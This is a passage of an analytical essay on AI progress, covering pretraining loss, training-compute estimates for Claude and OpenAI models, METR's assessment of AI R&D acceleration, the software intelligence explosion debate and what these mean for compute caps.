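These pairs separate pretraining from later training, but not scale from method. OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, so the 6.5-point difference between them could come largely from the additional compute. Two models with equal losses may also have different base models, because a developer could have improved a model's knowledge of medicine or history without changing how well it predicts OpenAI's code. According to Kaplan, some choices, such as how far the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, can worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model.

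A lower loss still raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but not by a constant number of points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but Astra scores 176.4, only 27 points above o3. In an analysis published on November 24, METR also found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4–10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. The extra pretraining may bring abilities that the index doesn't test, or it may overlap with what reasoning training had already provided.

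Pachocki's most striking evidence for loss as a measure of intelligence is that OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but objects that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. The mathematical results came from finished models with heavy post-training, so the losses alone can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

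### Training compute below 10^26 FLOP

On the day Kaplan published the losses, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and not just to more compute, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the statement, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

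Kaplan goes further and concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Mertens and colleagues credited compute with 80–90% of frontier performance, but they studied an earlier period without reasoning models, so both conclusions could be right. However, if outside estimates of an efficient developer's compute are double the true figure, an analysis like theirs will attribute to compute a factor of two that came from the developer's methods.

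The estimates can easily be that far off. In a discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who infers the size of models from their prices and the available chips, recalls estimating about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov halved the number of chips in that estimate and assumed that Anthropic trained with more precise, slower arithmetic. Together, these changes reduce the total about fourfold.

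McCandlish's statement covers only "most" models. Nesov observes that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. Anthropic sells several models of different sizes in each generation, so a majority can fall below the limit even if the most capable one is always above it. McCandlish says that some of the models below the limit advanced the frontier, but doesn't specify which ones or on what measure.

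An upper limit on training compute also gives little information about its growth. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model either and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (note reposted by Simon Willison, 2025). If 3.7 Sonnet used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a 2026 model used 8 × 10^25, both statements would be true and compute would have grown fourfold. Both would also be true if each model used 5 × 10^25 and compute hadn't grown at all, so calculating a rate of software progress requires the actual figures.

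McCandlish clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It still applies only to individual models, so it excludes most of a laboratory's compute use. Kaplan acknowledges that compute may remain the most important resource in AI research because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Suppose a laboratory keeps its final training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP but increases the compute it uses for experiments each year from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Compute per model hasn't changed, so any improvement counts as software progress, although the laboratory's total compute has grown sevenfold. That classification is correct when progress is measured against training FLOP, but it doesn't imply that the improvement was independent of compute.

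Training on text written by other models raises the same accounting problem as distillation. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a limit of 10^26 FLOP for Opus would omit the compute used to train Mythos, and part of Opus's apparent efficiency would come from that earlier, larger run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular reports from several companies would make this dependence on other models easier to detect, especially if they showed how much compute goes into teacher models and generated text.

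Anthropic has a stake in how people read the statement. Several American laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. Evidence that powerful models fall below the current threshold supports that recommendation. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, a flattering claim for a company that has just sold shares to the public, but admits that Anthropic can't see their figures. The company's interests are mixed, however, because the lower threshold would put more of its own models under regulation and publishing the compute limit gives competitors useful information.

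### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much more information than either company has published. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined internal benchmark scores, training compute in different areas and records of algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

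The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this acceleration. Compute could still have kept growing at its old rate and contributed as much each year as before, but all of the acceleration would then have to come from elsewhere.

This would require a very large increase in software progress. Suppose compute grows 4.1x a year and software improves 3x a year, the illustrative rates used earlier, and the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For the score to rise 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute, software progress would have to increase from 3x to about 29x a year, which is three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. These rates describe the industry rather than Anthropic in particular, but the same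 reasoning applies to any company whose compute growth stays constant.

Part of the apparent acceleration could come from the choice of models. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that the public models alone could support a different account, with one jump at Mythos and otherwise little change in the rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Kaplan's figures show how large the difference between released and internal models can be:

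| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The internal model from September scored 4.4 points higher than Opus 5.5, from the same month. The one from November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Mixing released and internal models can therefore exaggerate a trend. The AECI rose by about 23 points a year from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 5.5, but by about 26 if the line ends at September's internal model instead. METR had access to internal records and may have allowed for this effect, but adding the three internal models to a chart of public releases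 would probably exaggerate the trend.

METR thinks most of the current acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's extensive use of AI in its own research. Staff described large benefits in interviews and surveys. METR considers these accounts consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress but hard to interpret. The benefits came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than doing research alone. METR also believes other causes played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025.

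Large-scale reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for one of those causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic's acceleration is about the same size but came a year and a half later. If Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, that could explain its later acceleration, even if AI did not speed up the research.

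The published scores give this explanation some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with extended reasoning, came out after o1 but scored two points lower on the AECI. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. It also warns that the AECI concentrates on checkable tasks, where reinforcement learning helps most. However, 3.7 Sonnet falls within METR's baseline period, so at least the first gains from reasoning raised the earlier rate rather than the later one.

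Pretraining loss is a better test, because reinforcement learning can't lower it. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 (March 2023, with a loss of 0.313) and 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). It fell by 0.023 a year between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 5.5 (September 2026), or by 0.031 a year if the period extends to the best internal model in November. Late adoption of reinforcement learning can't explain this faster fall, but it could still explain much of the rise in scores in late 2025, with better pretraining contributing more in 2026.

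However, better pretraining doesn't prove that AI did the research. OpenAI's loss also fell much faster in 2026, and Pachocki, who can see the internal evidence, attributes only the smaller part of this to automation. If he is right, a laboratory's loss can start to fall much faster without AI having done most of the research. This doesn't refute METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because his account is about OpenAI.

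Most of the evidence that could settle the question for Anthropic is secret. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. METR reached its own conclusions and could say when they depended on redacted material. But even with full access, its staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

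## Whether algorithms can keep improving if compute stops growing

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but software might still improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. This matters because AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, and a laboratory can start more copies of an AI researcher much faster than anyone can build data centres. Whether better software alone could then produce ever faster progress depends on how much past software progress relied on growing compute.

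### How scale and software support each other

Better algorithms give developers a reason to spend more on compute, and Amodei's essay describes companies putting everything they save back into larger runs. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, although part of that pays for serving users. The incentive is strongest when algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, because scaling up then also increases the gain from each improvement.

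Larger runs also show which ideas work. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can also make a good idea look bad. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, yet it became very important once models were as capable as GPT-4. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) therefore predicts that AI agents will find pretraining hard to improve, because checking whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute, and that they will do better at improving prompts and the software around a model, where each test takes little compute.

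Forethought adds that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2026, flaws in the first implementation might cut its advantage over an LSTM from 1,000x to 100x, which would still be obvious. At the scale of a student project, the same flaws could hide the advantage completely.

Finally, research uses a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on compute as the other two. Epoch AI's explanation is that companies at the frontier face many plausible directions and have to pay for experiments to find out which work.

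### The compute behind past inventions

Most published algorithmic innovations needed little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in three and a half hours at 40% utilisation. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Some of these nine still needed many chips, because researchers need a cluster to test methods for spreading training across one.

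Among the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53x a year (95% interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Training compute for leading models grew 4–5x a year, so the typical published experiment became smaller relative to the frontier. If researchers had to test every idea at a fixed fraction of frontier scale, experiment compute would have grown as fast as training compute. The 2.53x figure may even overstate how fast research's compute needs grew, since people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to.

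But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, innovations that companies kept secret and most of the later tests of each idea on larger models. Paino's problem arises in those tests. The figures therefore show that people can invent important methods with little compute, but not that little compute is enough to find out which methods are reliable enough to use in a frontier run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it can, a growing population of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on fixed hardware, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. But if labour and compute are strong complements, fixed compute caps useful research however many researchers there are. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek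 from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace compute in the basic model, but not in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier models. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models, a question on which Barnett's data and Paino's remark conflict.

### The software-only intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the hardware stays the same. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain it with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, later four, and so on. Each doubling takes more papers than the last because the easy discoveries come first, and what matters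 is how many more:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers if each doubling needs 3x as many | Months | Papers if each doubling needs 1.5x as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. If it takes only half again as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time stays under eight months however many doublings there are. In reality, progress would slow as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those are.

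The usual measure of these returns is r. Doubling cumulative research effort R multiplies software efficiency A by 2^r, so A is proportional to R^r. Doubling A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort each time. On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so it has also doubled. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and progress accelerates. An r below 1 still allows rapid progress for a while. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, efficiency would grow 32-fold in about ten months before slowing further.

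Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Most of the published figures come from the work behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and Eth and Davidson collect them:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
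| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, where the 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both outcomes. Preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for language models.

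These estimates have several weaknesses. They usually measure research effort by counting researchers, which ignores changes in researcher quality. The image-recognition figure also measures training efficiency, whereas the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run and how good they are. More efficient training can allow a larger and more capable model, but each doubling of efficiency needn't double research output. The estimates also depend on the assumed rate of software progress. Replacing 3x a year with Anson Ho's best guess of 10x would roughly double r if nothing else changed, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3.

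Forecasts differ accordingly. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

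### The objection from scale-dependent gains

A more basic problem is that all estimates of r attribute the whole improvement in software to research effort, although the experimental reconstruction of progress suggests that much of it came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Compute would barely grow during a software intelligence explosion, so this source of improvement would disappear.

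Forethought uses extrapolations by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much less algorithms would have improved if compute had not grown. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, they would have become 155 times as efficient. Efficiency would have doubled about half as often, every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155x gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, which can happen only once.

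If software progress at fixed compute is half as fast, r is also halved. An r of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is otherwise sceptical of such obstacles, but accepts that this one could very plausibly block an explosion.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answered this objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). He agrees that scale dependence inflates r, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably compare each year's method with the previous year's. That comparison includes only one year of growth in compute, rather than all the growth since LSTMs.

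Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Using the 2025 method's scaling curve, it calculates that the old method would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of 3.3x. To find the gain at constant compute, the company should also use the 2026 method to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 method needs 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5x.

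Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, the correction lowers it by 24%. An r of 1.4 falls to 1.07, still just above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 falls to 0.91. Whether r stays above 1 therefore depends on how high the original estimate was, as well as on Davidson's made-up figures.

Measured slopes give some idea of how realistic those figures are. In the example, the gain grows roughly as the new method's compute to the power 0.26. The table keeps the reported gain of 3.3x at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and replaces that power with values implied by two of the experiments on architectures:

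| Growth of the gain with compute | Gain at 10^25 FLOP | Corrected r, if 1.4 before |
|---|---|---|
| C^0.04 (Chen and colleagues' grown models over ordinary transformers) | 3.2x | 1.35 |
| C^0.26 (Davidson's example) | 2.5x | 1.07 |
| C^0.39 (transformers over LSTMs, from Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.2x | 0.90 |

The correction would push r below 1 only if a typical year's inventions depended on scale nearly as much as the transformer did. The newer changes that researchers have tested publicly depend on scale far less, which supports Davidson's view. But those tests cover few methods and leave out reinforcement learning, which Forethought suspects depends strongly on scale.

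Davidson's calculation also leaves open whether researchers would have found the 2026 method's inventions without the larger experiments they ran between 2025 and 2026. Training that method with 2025 compute measures only how much those inventions help at that scale. If the larger experiments made the inventions possible, the growth in experimental compute should count as a research input, which lowers r further.

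Companies could determine the size of the correction with data they probably already have. For each generation of models, they would need to publish the scaling curve of the previous method and the performance of the new method at both the old and the new compute budget. They would also need to report how fast their research staff and experimental compute had grown. In a note on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists, METR (2026) likewise argues that laboratories could release much more. METR considers the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain part of the feedback loop, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

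### Other bottlenecks

Ho is more doubtful than Davidson. In Epoch AI's review of software progress, he guesses that compute bottlenecks will be strong, and puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15%. Automated researchers could escape the bottleneck by finding many large gains that work at any scale. Ho asks why humans haven't already found such gains if they exist, although the human record is weaker evidence about what millions of automated researchers could find. Better data might also help avoid the bottleneck, since a laboratory could build better practice environments for reinforcement learning without larger training runs.

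Scale dependence could also favor an explosion. Forethought suggests that each level of compute may make a new set of inventions worthwhile. If so, an explosion that began when training runs reached 10^32 FLOP could draw on methods that are useless at 10^27, and past returns would be a poor guide to how many such methods exist. This argument widens the uncertainty about r more than it raises the estimate, because nobody knows how productive the undiscovered methods would be.

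Data could become a bottleneck once AI systems surpass human researchers. Developers now improve their data largely by filtering human text and paying experts for demonstrations, and neither method can supply examples better than the best humans can produce. AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, which takes a lot of compute. They would also have to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written tutorials and programs from which current models learn about the transformer.

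Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without preventing it. If every doubling takes 50% longer than it otherwise would, each one still takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. This assumes the slowdown stays constant. If good data became harder to make with every step, r would fall. Past estimates of r also include gains from collecting human expertise, which may slow once that source runs out.

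In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions whether a laboratory could use so many AI researchers at once. Doubling the workers in a factory can double its output, but two research teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Some steps also have to wait for others. Engineers could not double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many there were, because they need time to try improvements and see the results. Similarly, more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

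The standard model allows for some duplication of effort, but it assumes that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead puts a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once, though better tools and coordination can raise it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still holds. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but not sufficient.

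There is little evidence on how fast the ceiling rises. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that adding agents solves many problems faster, but the benefit of adding more often shrinks quickly on harder problems. Yet many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI researchers may also be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read every experimental record. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to make a small GPT model train more efficiently, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

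Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) make a broader case for such tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One useful test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare how quickly their methods improve. This would directly measure how much limited compute slows algorithmic progress, which historical data can't do because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown together.

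The assumption of fixed hardware is artificial. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models several kinds of research that make one another more productive, along with an economy in which higher output pays for more research. These links can make growth explosive even when software research alone would slow down. Reinvestment is part of this feedback loop, but it works only as fast as factories and data centres can be built.

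### What this means for limits on compute

Governments could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips a developer owns, or both. These two kinds of limit would have different effects if algorithmic gains depend on scale. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would fit under the cap in 6.3 years. If progress at fixed compute is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7x a year, it would take 12.6 years. The cap would then last longer, which would weaken the case for restricting research.

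The opposite policy looks less promising. A plan called AI 2040 would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. But larger runs would make scale-dependent inventions more valuable and easier to notice, so people would probably find them anyway.

Limits on research compute would have to be very strict to prevent most algorithmic innovations. Barnett calculates that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. On current trends, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so caps near those levels could begin to slow research. Researchers would probably adapt by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

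Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival countries. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, expects the controls to slow the most important discoveries, because inventions that depend on large compute account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. They differ because Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Josephson weights each by the size of its gain. The transformer, the largest of Josephson's examples, would have fit easily within Barnett's strictest caps. A country with few chips could therefore invent something as important as the transformer, but it would have trouble confirming the invention's value at scale and would gain much less from using it.

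If Trammell is right that coordination limits research, a cap on the number of chips would matter less once a laboratory had more AI researchers than it could use. Faster chips would still help, because they shorten the steps that researchers can't do in parallel. If Davidson is right that r stays above 1 at constant compute, limits on hardware could delay an explosion but not rule it out. A developer below the limit could then improve its models enormously without buying a chip or starting a larger training run. Because of this possibility, Eth and Davidson recommend that governments also monitor companies' research progress and test the models those companies use internally.
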